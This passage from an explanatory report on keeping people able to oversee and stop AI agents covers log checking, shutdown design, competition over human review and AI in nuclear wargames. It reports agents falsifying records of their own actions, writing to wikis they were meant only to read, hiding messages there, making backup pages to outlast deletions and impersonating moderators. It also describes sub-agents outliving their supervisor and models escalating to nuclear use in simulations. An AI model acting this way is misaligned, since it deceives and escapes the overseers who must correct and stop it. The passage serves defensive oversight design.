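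Agents had also falsified some of the raw records, with at least one false entry about their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but better falsifications would have been harder to find. A company should therefore keep its records of agents' actions on a separate system that the agents cannot reach. This costs money and gives the company another system to secure.

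Reviewers can check how complete a log is by comparing it with a separate record. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. The power company could likewise sample its bids from the market operator's records and look for each one in its own logs.

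To find cases in which Claude had reached real systems during tests, Anthropic used software to search transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the software flagged. This process found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding known cases is a useful check, but four are too few to show how many unfamiliar ones the process would miss. The software could find only what its designers had thought to look for, and the second stage relied on Claude to review records of Claude's own behavior.

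Using a model from another company should help, but the 60% figure suggests that it would still make many of the same errors. Whichever model the power company chooses, the tool should link every statement in a summary to the original log entry so that reviewers can check a random sample. If a reviewer checks 20 statements and finds no mistakes, about 14% of the tool's statements could still plausibly be wrong. Bringing that figure down to 1% takes about 300 checks without a mistake, or ten hours at two minutes each. The company would have to repeat these checks whenever it changed the tool or the agents started writing their logs differently.

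## Making sure a person can stop every system involved

Once a reviewer discovers that the agents are acting on false information, someone has to stop them. That person needs both the authority and the technical means to stop every relevant system. At the power company, a night supervisor might have a pause button but need permission to use it from a director who is at home without access to the control system. Neither of them can pause the other five firms' agents.

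People with the authority to stop a system may also hesitate to use it. Suppose a needless pause costs the company $50,000 in missed trades. A supervisor who expects to be blamed for such a loss will wait until the danger is certain, which may be too late. The company could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for a stop made in good faith, though staff will probably judge the promise by how the company responds to the first false alarm.

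### The agents on a German wiki

In June 2026 the moderator of DseWiki, a German website, tried to stop a group of AI agents but had no control over the agents themselves. DseWiki is a 25-year-old programming wiki that any visitor can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade when agents began leaving messages for each other there. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the episode from the wiki's edit history, including pages that the moderator had deleted. It reports about 18,000 posts, on DseWiki and other sites, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Reported totals for DseWiki alone are roughly 17,000 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026) and more than 15,000 (Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026).

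As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had given the agents a timed exercise in looking up facts on the web. The agents had many minutes for the first question but only about a minute for each later one. OpenAI apparently meant them only to read websites. Some agents found they could edit old wikis anyway and began storing answers where other agents could find them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
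|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents first post on DseWiki, mostly lists of links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and cleans them up |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | An agent makes a backup page to outlast the deletions |
| 21 June | Network addresses linked to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
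| 22 June | The edits stop abruptly |
| 26 June | 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last few edits, on a different topic |

The moderator had authority over the wiki and could delete pages. But in the week from 16 June the agents made an edit every 46 seconds on average, day and night, and deleting a page did not affect the agent that had written it. One agent worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a copy of a page with a name starting with ZZZ. The agent may only have been protecting notes that helped with the exercise, rather than resisting human control, but the moderator had the same extra work either way.

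Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI's staff found the messages and shut the agents down. The timing supports this, since the edits stopped the day after the first visits from OpenAI's addresses. But the researchers could see only what the agents had posted, and the exercise might have been about to end anyway. The edits in July suggest that the shutdown was incomplete, or that OpenAI later started other agents that could still write to the wiki.

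OpenAI has confirmed that its agents wrote to several websites. In a 5 September statement, reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company treated the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in ways its developers did not intend. OpenAI considered it similar to cases it had already disclosed, and said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Nolan notes that the company did not say what it had known or when it found out. On 16 September, OpenAI published its own voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

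Cleaning up DseWiki completely would not have ended the messages, because the agents were using other sites too. Investigators' counts differ, but those who spoke to Reuters agreed on more than ten (Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). Von Arx's group counted 23. Each site's owner could block the agents only on that site. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI's agents had made unapproved edits and had tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, adds that the agents' heavy traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May, but that the foundation found no evidence of coordination on its sites.

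People who are able to stop agents may still decide not to. On 27 June, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to evaluations and decided that they didn't need to stop the run, according to a timeline that Von Arx and colleagues compiled partly from OpenAI's account. Twelve days later, agents began the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers believe that these agents were a separate group from the ones on the wiki, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether stopping the run in June would have prevented the attack. But tracing unusual activity to a test doesn't show that the activity is harmless. A company could require staff to pause a run until they can show that it is.

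### Sub-agents that keep running

Agents are harder to stop when they can start other agents. A supervising agent often divides up a job and starts a sub-agent for each part. If a person stops only the supervising agent, the sub-agents may carry on, because each has its own instructions and access to tools. Similarly, on many ordinary computer systems, ending a program doesn't end the programs it started, which keep running as "orphans".

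Suppose one of the power company's bidding agents starts five sub-agents and tells each to keep buying until it has 50 MW. A person sees the total rising and stops the bidding agent. The five sub-agents can still buy 250 MW between them, and the agent that would have told them to stop is no longer running.

Recursive shutdown passes a stop command from each agent to every agent it has started, and so on down the chain. If the software stops the sub-agents first, a supervising agent may treat their lack of response as a crash and start replacements, but stopping the supervising agent first may lose the only list of sub-agents. It is safer to block the creation of new agents, then stop the existing ones using a list that ordinary software keeps outside the agents' control, and finally check whether anything is still acting.

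A stop order sent through the agents also depends on every one of them obeying it. If each of the company's 40 agents obeys a stop order 99% of the time and their failures are independent, all 40 will stop only 67% of the time. The company can do better by cutting off something that all the agents need. If every bid passes through one gateway to the market, closing the gateway blocks new bids from all the agents, including any the staff have forgotten. Closing it won't block orders that a dispatch agent sends to power stations by another route. A gateway can also fail to block everything it should. OpenAI's agents, for example, found a way to write to websites that they were supposed to be able only to read.

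### Limited lifetimes and caps

An agent with a limited lifetime may run only for a set period, and it stops unless software in the control room renews its permission. When the supervisor halts the renewals, every such agent stops within that period, however many levels down it is and even if no stop order reaches it.

A shorter permission period lets the supervisor stop the agents sooner but makes accidental stops more likely. In the running example, the line overloads 131 seconds after the error begins, so permission that lasts ten minutes would expire too late. Permission that lasts 60 seconds could work if the supervisor acted within about a minute, but then a one-minute network fault could stop all 40 agents when nothing else was wrong. The agents must also be unable to renew their own permission or each other's.

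A cap on the number of agents keeps the group small enough to track. If each agent may start three others, one agent can lead to a total of 121 after four levels. Limiting the chain to two levels keeps the total at 13. Limiting how many sub-agents each agent may start doesn't limit the total if the chain has no end, so the company also needs a cap on the whole group. Reid and colleagues include replicating populations of agents among the failures that motivate their framework. The drawback of a low cap is that the company may want extra agents just when something goes wrong.

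Agents' actions can also continue to have effects after the agents stop. A bid stays in the market until someone withdraws it, and a scheduled command still runs at the appointed time. Later agents can act on messages that earlier ones left, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that training may have taught OpenAI's models which wiki to use. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it is true, shutting down one set of agents would have left that knowledge in the model, and the next set could have used it. The power company's stop procedure should at least withdraw open bids, cancel scheduled commands and revoke the agents' access to outside accounts.

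### The collision over Überlingen

A person who can reach every system may still cause harm by giving an instruction to only one of them. Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) published its investigation in 2004.

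Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and gives pilots instructions for avoiding them. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their units exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was also guiding a delayed flight towards another airport from a second workstation while his colleague rested. Technicians were working on the radar and telephone systems, which left him without the usual visual warning of a conflict. He noticed the danger late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

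The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend, even though their co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. Both aircraft descended and collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The aircraft would probably have passed safely if the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed, and the controller's plan could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. But TCAS instructions did not appear on the controller's screen, so he didn't know he was undoing a coordinated manoeuvre. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but he apparently missed the message.

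The BFU named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS instructions as immediate causes. It also criticised the staffing in Zurich and found that the rules and manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions above TCAS, which it treated as an additional aid. A similar conflict had already led to a near-collision between two Japanese airliners in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend while TCAS was instructing them to climb. The last-moment manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

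A supervisor of AI agents could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose two of the power company's agents have arranged for a battery to supply 100 MW until a power station is ready to take over. A supervisor who sees only that the battery is draining unusually fast might stop it, creating a 100 MW gap that neither agent has planned for. The supervisor's screen should therefore show which other agents are relying on an agent before the supervisor confirms an instruction to that agent.

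### Whose instruction prevails

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even when it contradicts a controller's. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Engineers also updated the software to make TCAS better at detecting when one aircraft is not complying and at reversing the other's instruction. The European Union required existing airliners to have the new version by December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

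For a few seconds, then, TCAS's instructions take priority over the human controller's. This is the opposite of what most people mean by human oversight, but it makes sense here because TCAS coordinates both aircraft and measures their positions about once a second, more often than the controller's radar does. It also has one narrow job, which engineers have tested in a very large number of simulated encounters. AI agents that negotiate with each other in free text have no comparable record, so the aviation rule is a poor argument for letting them overrule a supervisor.

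The power company can copy the practice of deciding in advance which system or person takes precedence. Equipment that disconnects an overloaded line would come first, because it works in a fraction of a second and prevents physical damage. The market operator's instructions about the shared line would come next, followed by those of each firm's supervisor, and then by the agents' own decisions and agreements. If two supervisors at the company disagree, the more cautious instruction could win. The company would need to decide beforehand which instruction that is, because starting a power station may be safer than leaving it off.

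Agents also need a way to check who sent an instruction. Von Arx and colleagues found that some agents on DseWiki impersonated the site's moderators. If the power company's agents obeyed any message that appeared to come from the control room, an outsider or another agent could shut them down, or restart them after a person had stopped them. Stop and restart orders should therefore travel through a separate channel that agents can't write to.

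### A safe state for the whole group

An emergency stop can itself be dangerous. Suppose the company's agents control power stations and batteries that supply 2,000 MW on the cold evening in the running example. Switching everything off would turn an overloaded line into a blackout.

The company therefore needs a safe state, a condition the whole group can enter without causing further harm while people work out what is wrong. For the buying agents, this could mean making no new purchases. Power stations could hold their current output, and a station already starting up would continue. If the agents have switched a station off because of the bad forecast, a person would have to order the restart.

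This freeze is safe only for a while. If demand is rising by 10 MW a minute and 200 MW of spare generation can respond automatically, staff have 20 minutes to take over by hand. A battery may run flat sooner. The safe state therefore needs a time limit, and enough people on duty who know how to run the stations without the agents. If a company's staff have lost those skills, it can still stop the agents, but not for long.

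Firms can also create a new problem if each enters its own safe state without considering the others. Suppose unplanned imports reach 1,050 MW, 50 MW more than the line can carry. All six firms notice, and each cuts its purchases by 150 MW. Together they cut 900 MW, when 150 MW would have brought the line below its limit with some room to spare. The region then lacks 750 MW that the line could have delivered. If the market operator coordinates the response, each firm needs to cut only 25 MW.

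Sometimes every option may cause harm. If the region can't cover its demand without overloading the line, the operator may have to cut off one district on purpose to keep power on everywhere else. Grid operators already plan for this, and it is better for people to choose the order of disconnection in advance, with hospitals last, than for agents or a tired supervisor to improvise it.

Stopping an agent suddenly can be dangerous, so the stop mechanism should be designed carefully. Leaving it out would not remove the danger, because a power cut, a software fault or a supplier's outage can also stop an agent suddenly. For each agent, the designer can ask what would happen if it stopped now and nobody replaced it for an hour. If the result would be a blackout, the company should arrange a manual backup before giving an agent that job.

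### Contacts and rehearsals

Before the Überlingen collision, air traffic controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger on their own equipment. They tried repeatedly to phone the Zurich controller to warn him, but the main telephone system was out of service for maintenance and they could not get through on the backup line.

Website owners who find unwanted agents may not know which company to contact. About half of the agent accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Nolan, but anyone can choose such a name. Volunteers have linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they have not traced most of the new ones to any company. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. Wikimedia wants AI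 companies to make their systems easy for site owners to identify.

An agent could carry a verifiable identifier linked to a person on duty who can stop it. A market operator can require this of every firm that joins, but nobody can require it on the public internet, so agents whose owners don't want to be found will remain anonymous there. Legal reporting duties work too slowly to make up for this. Nolan explains that the European Union's AI Act gives providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most severe. The agents on DseWiki could make more than 3,500 edits in two days at their busiest.

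The power company and the other five firms could give the market operator a list of duty officers, with a second way to reach each by phone. They could also agree that each officer will pause purchases for ten minutes at the operator's request, even if no one yet knows whose agents are at fault. This would give the operator some contractual authority over the firms' agents that it otherwise lacks. Requests should go through the operator, since a firm that could pause its rivals directly might do so for its own advantage when prices are high.

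Rehearsals can reveal gaps in a plan that looks complete. The company could first rehearse a shutdown on a copy of the system, then on the real one during a quiet hour, and later with the other firms. After each rehearsal, staff should check the market operator's records for new bids. Any bid made after the stop came from an agent or scheduled command that they had missed. Some rehearsals should take place with the usual supervisor absent or the main phone line disconnected. A real shutdown carries some risk even on a mild Sunday morning, and success then is fairly weak evidence that the plan would work on a cold evening. The copy should therefore also simulate high demand and a power line close to its limit.

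Staff need to practise the restart as well. If forty agents restart at once, they will all detect the same shortage and may all try to fill it. The forecasting agents should restart first, with data that a person has checked. The buying agents should follow a few at a time while someone watches the total on the line.

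## Keeping people in the loop when rivals or other organisations do not

Human review takes time, so a rival that skips it can trade faster. Suppose one of the five other firms stops asking people to approve its bids. Its agents can buy cheap power within a second of it going on sale, while the power company's bid is still waiting for a reviewer. The company's managers may then drop review too, even if they believe both firms would be safer keeping it.

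### A payoff table for two firms

Suppose two firms each earn $10 million a month when both work at the same speed. If only one of them drops human review, it takes $4 million a month from the other. Each firm that drops review also adds one percentage point to the monthly chance of a regional blackout, which would cost each firm $200 million. That added risk costs each of them an average of $2 million a month.

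This table gives expected monthly profits in millions of dollars, with the company's first and its rival's second.

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps review** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **Company drops review** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If the rival keeps human review, the company earns 12 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the company earns 6 by dropping it too and 4 by keeping it. The company earns more by dropping review whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. Both firms therefore drop it and earn 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

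Better information about the risk wouldn't help here. The managers in this example know the exact chance of a blackout and still drop review, because most of the harm from their choice falls on someone else.

### Raising the cost of disaster or lowering the cost of review

A firm that drops review gains $4 million a month, but its expected monthly costs rise by 1% of what it would lose in a blackout. Dropping review loses the firm money if a blackout would cost it more than $400 million. At $500 million, a firm that drops review while its rival keeps it earns $9 million a month instead of $10 million. If its rival has dropped review, the firm earns $1 million a month by keeping it and nothing by dropping it. Each firm therefore keeps review without any agreement.

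The risk of a loss gives a firm reason to keep human review only if the firm itself would bear the loss. A blackout might cost the region $10 billion, but a firm that pays only $200 million of this will still drop review. A regulator could make firms pay more through fines or liability, but a firm worth $300 million can't lose more than that. Its expected loss from dropping review is therefore at most $3 million a month, however large the fine.

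Cheaper review can also give a company reason to keep people in the loop. If software sends only 5% of requests to people, dropping the remaining review might gain the company $1 million a month, less than the $2 million it adds to the company's expected blackout costs. A market-wide limit on speed has a similar effect. If agents can revise their purchases only once a minute, a firm gains little by answering in one second instead of 50.

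### Repeated play

The two firms compete every month, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. Suppose the company keeps review until it discovers that its rival has dropped it, then drops review for good. A rival that drops review first earns an extra $2 million a month until the company finds out. After that, it earns $4 million a month less than it did before dropping review.

Whether cheating pays depends on how soon the company finds out and how much the rival cares about later profits. Let d be the value the rival places on next month's profit compared with this month's, and k the number of months before discovery. Keeping review is at least as profitable as cheating if

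d^k ≥ 1/3

If d is 0.9, this holds when discovery takes ten months or less. A firm close to bankruptcy might have a d of 0.5, and then the company would have to discover the cheating within a month.

Carrying out the threat would punish the company's rival by making a blackout more likely for everyone, so a fine or temporary exclusion from the market would be safer. Repetition helps less if the firms know which round is last, because nobody can punish cheating afterwards. It also offers little protection against a disaster so large that no further rounds follow.

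### Verifying what a rival does

Response times give the market operator some evidence of whether a person approved a bid. If a firm's agents respond to an unexpected price within a second, no person has approved that particular bid. But a two-minute delay proves little, because software can wait. The operator could also inspect approval records and interview reviewers, though firms may object that this exposes their trading strategies. Even then, a reviewer who approves everything can leave much the same records as a careful one.

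Verification is most valuable when one careless firm is enough to cause the disaster. Suppose the first firm to drop review adds two percentage points to the monthly chance of a blackout, and the second adds nothing because one unsupervised group of agents can already overload the line. If a blackout costs each firm $300 million, the payoffs become:

| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
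| **Company keeps review** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **Company drops review** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Each firm now does best by matching the other. The company should keep review if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will, so a trustworthy inspection could be enough to keep review in place even without a fine. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if an inspection had confirmed that the rival was keeping review, the company would only have learned that it could safely cheat.

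Trust is harder to maintain among more firms. If the company is 90% sure that any given rival is keeping human review, and its five rivals choose independently, it can be only 59% sure that all five are keeping it.

### How competition could remove people step by step

The payoff tables cover a single decision about review. Some researchers argue that many such decisions could gradually remove people from control of the whole economy.

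In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and managers find that it can do most of their jobs. Companies that automate less fall behind. The highly automated ones increasingly trade with each other, because they negotiate faster than people can, and within a few years they replace most of their remaining staff. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and it is hard to make a legal case against them because goods are cheap and plentiful. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

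Critch tells several versions of this story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with their customers, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. Events happen in a different order in each version but lead to the same result, because competition keeps rewarding whoever removes the next delay. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the distracted one catches up. It may be easier to change the whole group's plans than to keep one member away. Similarly, a firm that insists on human review may lose customers without slowing its industry down.

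*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to governments and culture as well as the economy. It argues that these systems serve people reasonably well partly because the systems need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI replaces most labour, people lose their income and much of their bargaining power.

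Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to put them out of business. Companies would also stop training people for work they expect to automate, which would leave fewer people able to check the AI systems' work. These changes could reinforce each other, since companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws that might limit it. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. All of this could happen without any single AI system seeking power or disobeying its owner.

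### Replies to the competition argument

One objection is that a company can run without human workers and still use its profits for people's benefit, as long as its AI systems really do what the shareholders want. If food or clean water became scarce, those systems would work to secure them. On this view, the production web story depends on the unstated assumption that the individual systems are faulty, and the remedy is to fix them.

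Defenders of the argument can answer that the owners themselves would give up control gradually. A board that meets its automated chief executive every week may find that the meetings slow the company down and cut them to once a month, then once a year. The software obeys the board throughout. Each board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but none wants to do so alone, as in the first payoff table.

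A second objection is that looking after people might use only a tiny share of a very rich economy's resources, so a company that spent this share would hardly be less competitive. This is persuasive for an economy that is already rich, but less so while companies are still competing for position and a small delay can lose a contract.

People could also make agreements, perhaps with help from the same AI systems. Critch himself notes research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. He recommends both reducing competitive pressure and making individual systems safer, which he regards as complementary. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, shared by accounts of gradual disempowerment, that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. A serious accident or a political backlash could interrupt it and give people time to change the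 rules.

The argument is strongest as an explanation of why a firm's promise to keep human review may not last. It is much weaker as a forecast of human extinction, which requires many further steps whose likelihood neither work estimates. Neither work measures how much human oversight costs a company, although the results in the payoff tables depend entirely on that cost. A power company can estimate it by comparing the profits on reviewed and unreviewed bids.

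### RAND's wargame

Military rivals have stronger reasons to hurry than electricity firms do, since the slower side may lose its forces before it can use them. RAND, an American research organisation, explored this for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) with a wargame, in which people play the decision-makers in an imagined conflict.

Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, describes the game's set-up in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All of them had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions that fast. They had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and that no one would care much. But Wong recalls that "it was a different game"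 after the fighting began to kill people.

Players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal how determined they were, much as a government might move troops to a border. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) uses the example of a naval blockade to explain why this could work. The defender sets its weapons to fire at any ship that comes too close and tells the attacker it has done so. The attacker can no longer hope that a frightened officer will decide not to fire.

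Sacks considers this stable only if the weapons behave predictably and the attacker understands the warning. The defender is bluffing if the weapons are unreliable, and an attacker who doesn't get the warning may sail into the danger zone without knowing it. The tactic also gives governments a reason besides saving time to remove people from the loop, because a threat can be more believable when nobody can call it off.

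The speed of the autonomous systems in RAND's game led to unintended escalation, which Wong says people didn't expect and couldn't manage. According to the report, machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Laird, 2020), by a contributor to the RAND report, describes how this could happen. If one side reduces its attacks to make room for negotiations, an autonomous system programmed to exploit every opportunity may treat the lull as a good moment to attack. Each side's leaders may also strike first because they fear losing their forces within minutes. Once the fighting moves faster than political decisions, leaders have little time to exchange messages or look for a way out.

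*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* offers a partial counterargument, which is that the effect of AI on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on whether each side can still retaliate after an attack. A government confident that it could retaliate has less reason to rush, however fast its opponent's machines are.

A single exploratory game can show that a sequence of events is possible and reveal problems its designers had missed. Wong quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that haven't occurred to them. But one game can't show how often machine speed would cause escalation, or separate the effect of speed from those of the scenario and players. For that, researchers would have to run the game many times, with and without fast autonomous systems. The game also predates today's AI agents, which may behave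 quite differently from its machines.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models can easily play a wargame many times. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared them with national security experts. An early version of the study used 107 experts, and the later version used 214, in 48 teams. In the game, the experts advised the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. Three old OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulated similar teams playing the same game.

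The models and the experts chose about half of the 21 possible actions equally often. They differed on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive. The models also imitated individual people poorly. Their simulated teams hardly ever argued, and describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. Another early study, summarised by Stanford HAI, tested five models without human oversight and found that they escalated in ways that were hard to predict.

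*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games, though AI companies have since released more capable ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

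Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made its already extreme choices worse. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other became less aggressive only 25% of the time.

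GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just before the deadline. Its earlier restraint was poor evidence of what it would do as the deadline approached. Rivals who rely on repeated play to build trust could face the same problem.

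### Whether the models or their goals explain the escalation

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that a game's goals may matter more than the models' dispositions. League and Dawson had AI players act for two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, even when one country received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave that country the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

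League and Dawson, who work at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, don't claim to have settled the question. They ran each of their three versions only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Other researchers blame the models' training text, which contains much more about threats and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson propose running one model through a single scenario a few hundred times, changing only who sets the goals and whether the model picks from a list. This would be fairly inexpensive, but surprisingly, nobody seems to have done it yet.

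Payne's results partly fit the objection. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines than in games without them, so a fixed disposition can't explain everything. But each deadline came with its own scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Claude's typical level of escalation was about equally high with and without a deadline, which suggests that differences between models matter too.

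An older exercise is also evidence that AI isn't always more aggressive than people. In NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI team and a human team each advised the United States in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. China invaded Taiwan in the game against the AI team, which was more cautious, and backed down in the game against the human team. Each team played only one game, so the difference could be chance, but it shows that cautious advice isn't necessarily safe.

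Even if goals explain most of the escalation, that would be only slightly reassuring, because governments in a real crisis have goals and deadlines. But it would give the people in charge something they can control, since they could check what goal an AI adviser is working towards and ask for its advice under a different one. None of these simulations included a person who could reject a model's choice, so they can't show whether human approval would have prevented the nuclear attacks.

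### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such agreement between military rivals was unusual, but it was a political statement, not a treaty, and it included no technical standard or provision for inspections.

A year later, on 1 December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the official record of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution calls for "human control and oversight" of these systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons, according to a United Nations press release. General Assembly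 resolutions of this kind don't legally bind governments.

RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) says that every country with nuclear weapons abstained or voted against the resolution, but that it has some value as a basis for further talks. The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which it argued could lead to centralised global control of a critical technology.

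On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons asked nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons are also in trouble, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026).

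### Warning and advice systems

The statement by Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information used to make it. Its wording would allow an AI system to detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final choice. That person might have only minutes to decide and no independent evidence. In the false alarm of 1983, people kept control of the weapons, and the danger came from the warning system.

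RAND (2018) raised this possibility early on, noting that an AI with no connection to missile launchers could still advise people on whether to escalate. Governments are already modernising these systems. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* describes US plans to improve attack warning and "decision-support technology", part of a programme that the Congressional Budget Office expected in 2019 to cost $77 billion over ten years. Better warning could prevent a mistaken launch, so a complete ban on AI in these systems might make them less safe. The harder task is making sure the person who decides can check the warning against a separate source.

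Some promises cover more than the 2024 statement. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decision or needed to carry it out. The 2025 UN resolution also applies to command and communications systems as a whole. But a president can change US policy, and the nuclear-armed countries didn't support the resolution.

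### Why these promises are hard to verify

Inspectors can count missiles and bombers, but they can't see from outside whether a person or a program makes a decision. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) points out that autonomy depends mostly on software, so an autonomous drone can look the same as a remotely piloted one. A country could also change the software after an inspection. Nuclear command systems are especially hard to inspect, because a rival that understood them well enough to verify human control might also learn how to disable them.

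Military agreements have a mixed record even when violations are visible. CNAS describes a 1972 agreement between the US and Soviet navies that reduced collisions and near-collisions, although Soviet ships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. Agreements between India and China didn't prevent deadly fighting on their border in 2020, but they may have limited the deaths, since the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.

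CNAS recommends starting with rules that are easier for countries to check, such as keeping armed uncrewed vehicles out of certain areas. It also proposes a standard way for a country to signal that it has lost control of a vehicle. An agreement not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles would be harder to check, but still easier to check than how a president reaches a decision.

A promise that nobody can verify may still hold if breaking it would be against a country's own interests. Nuclear war would do so much damage to each side that keeping a person in charge of the final decision could be the better choice whatever the other side does, as in the payoff example with a $500 million loss. Leaders also have their own reasons not to hand that decision to a machine. The pressure to automate is greater for warning and advice, where saving a few minutes could give a president more time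 to think. A government can use AI for these tasks without breaking the 2024 promise, and its rivals may have no way of knowing how much the president relies on it.

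## Testing the oversight and showing it to a regulator

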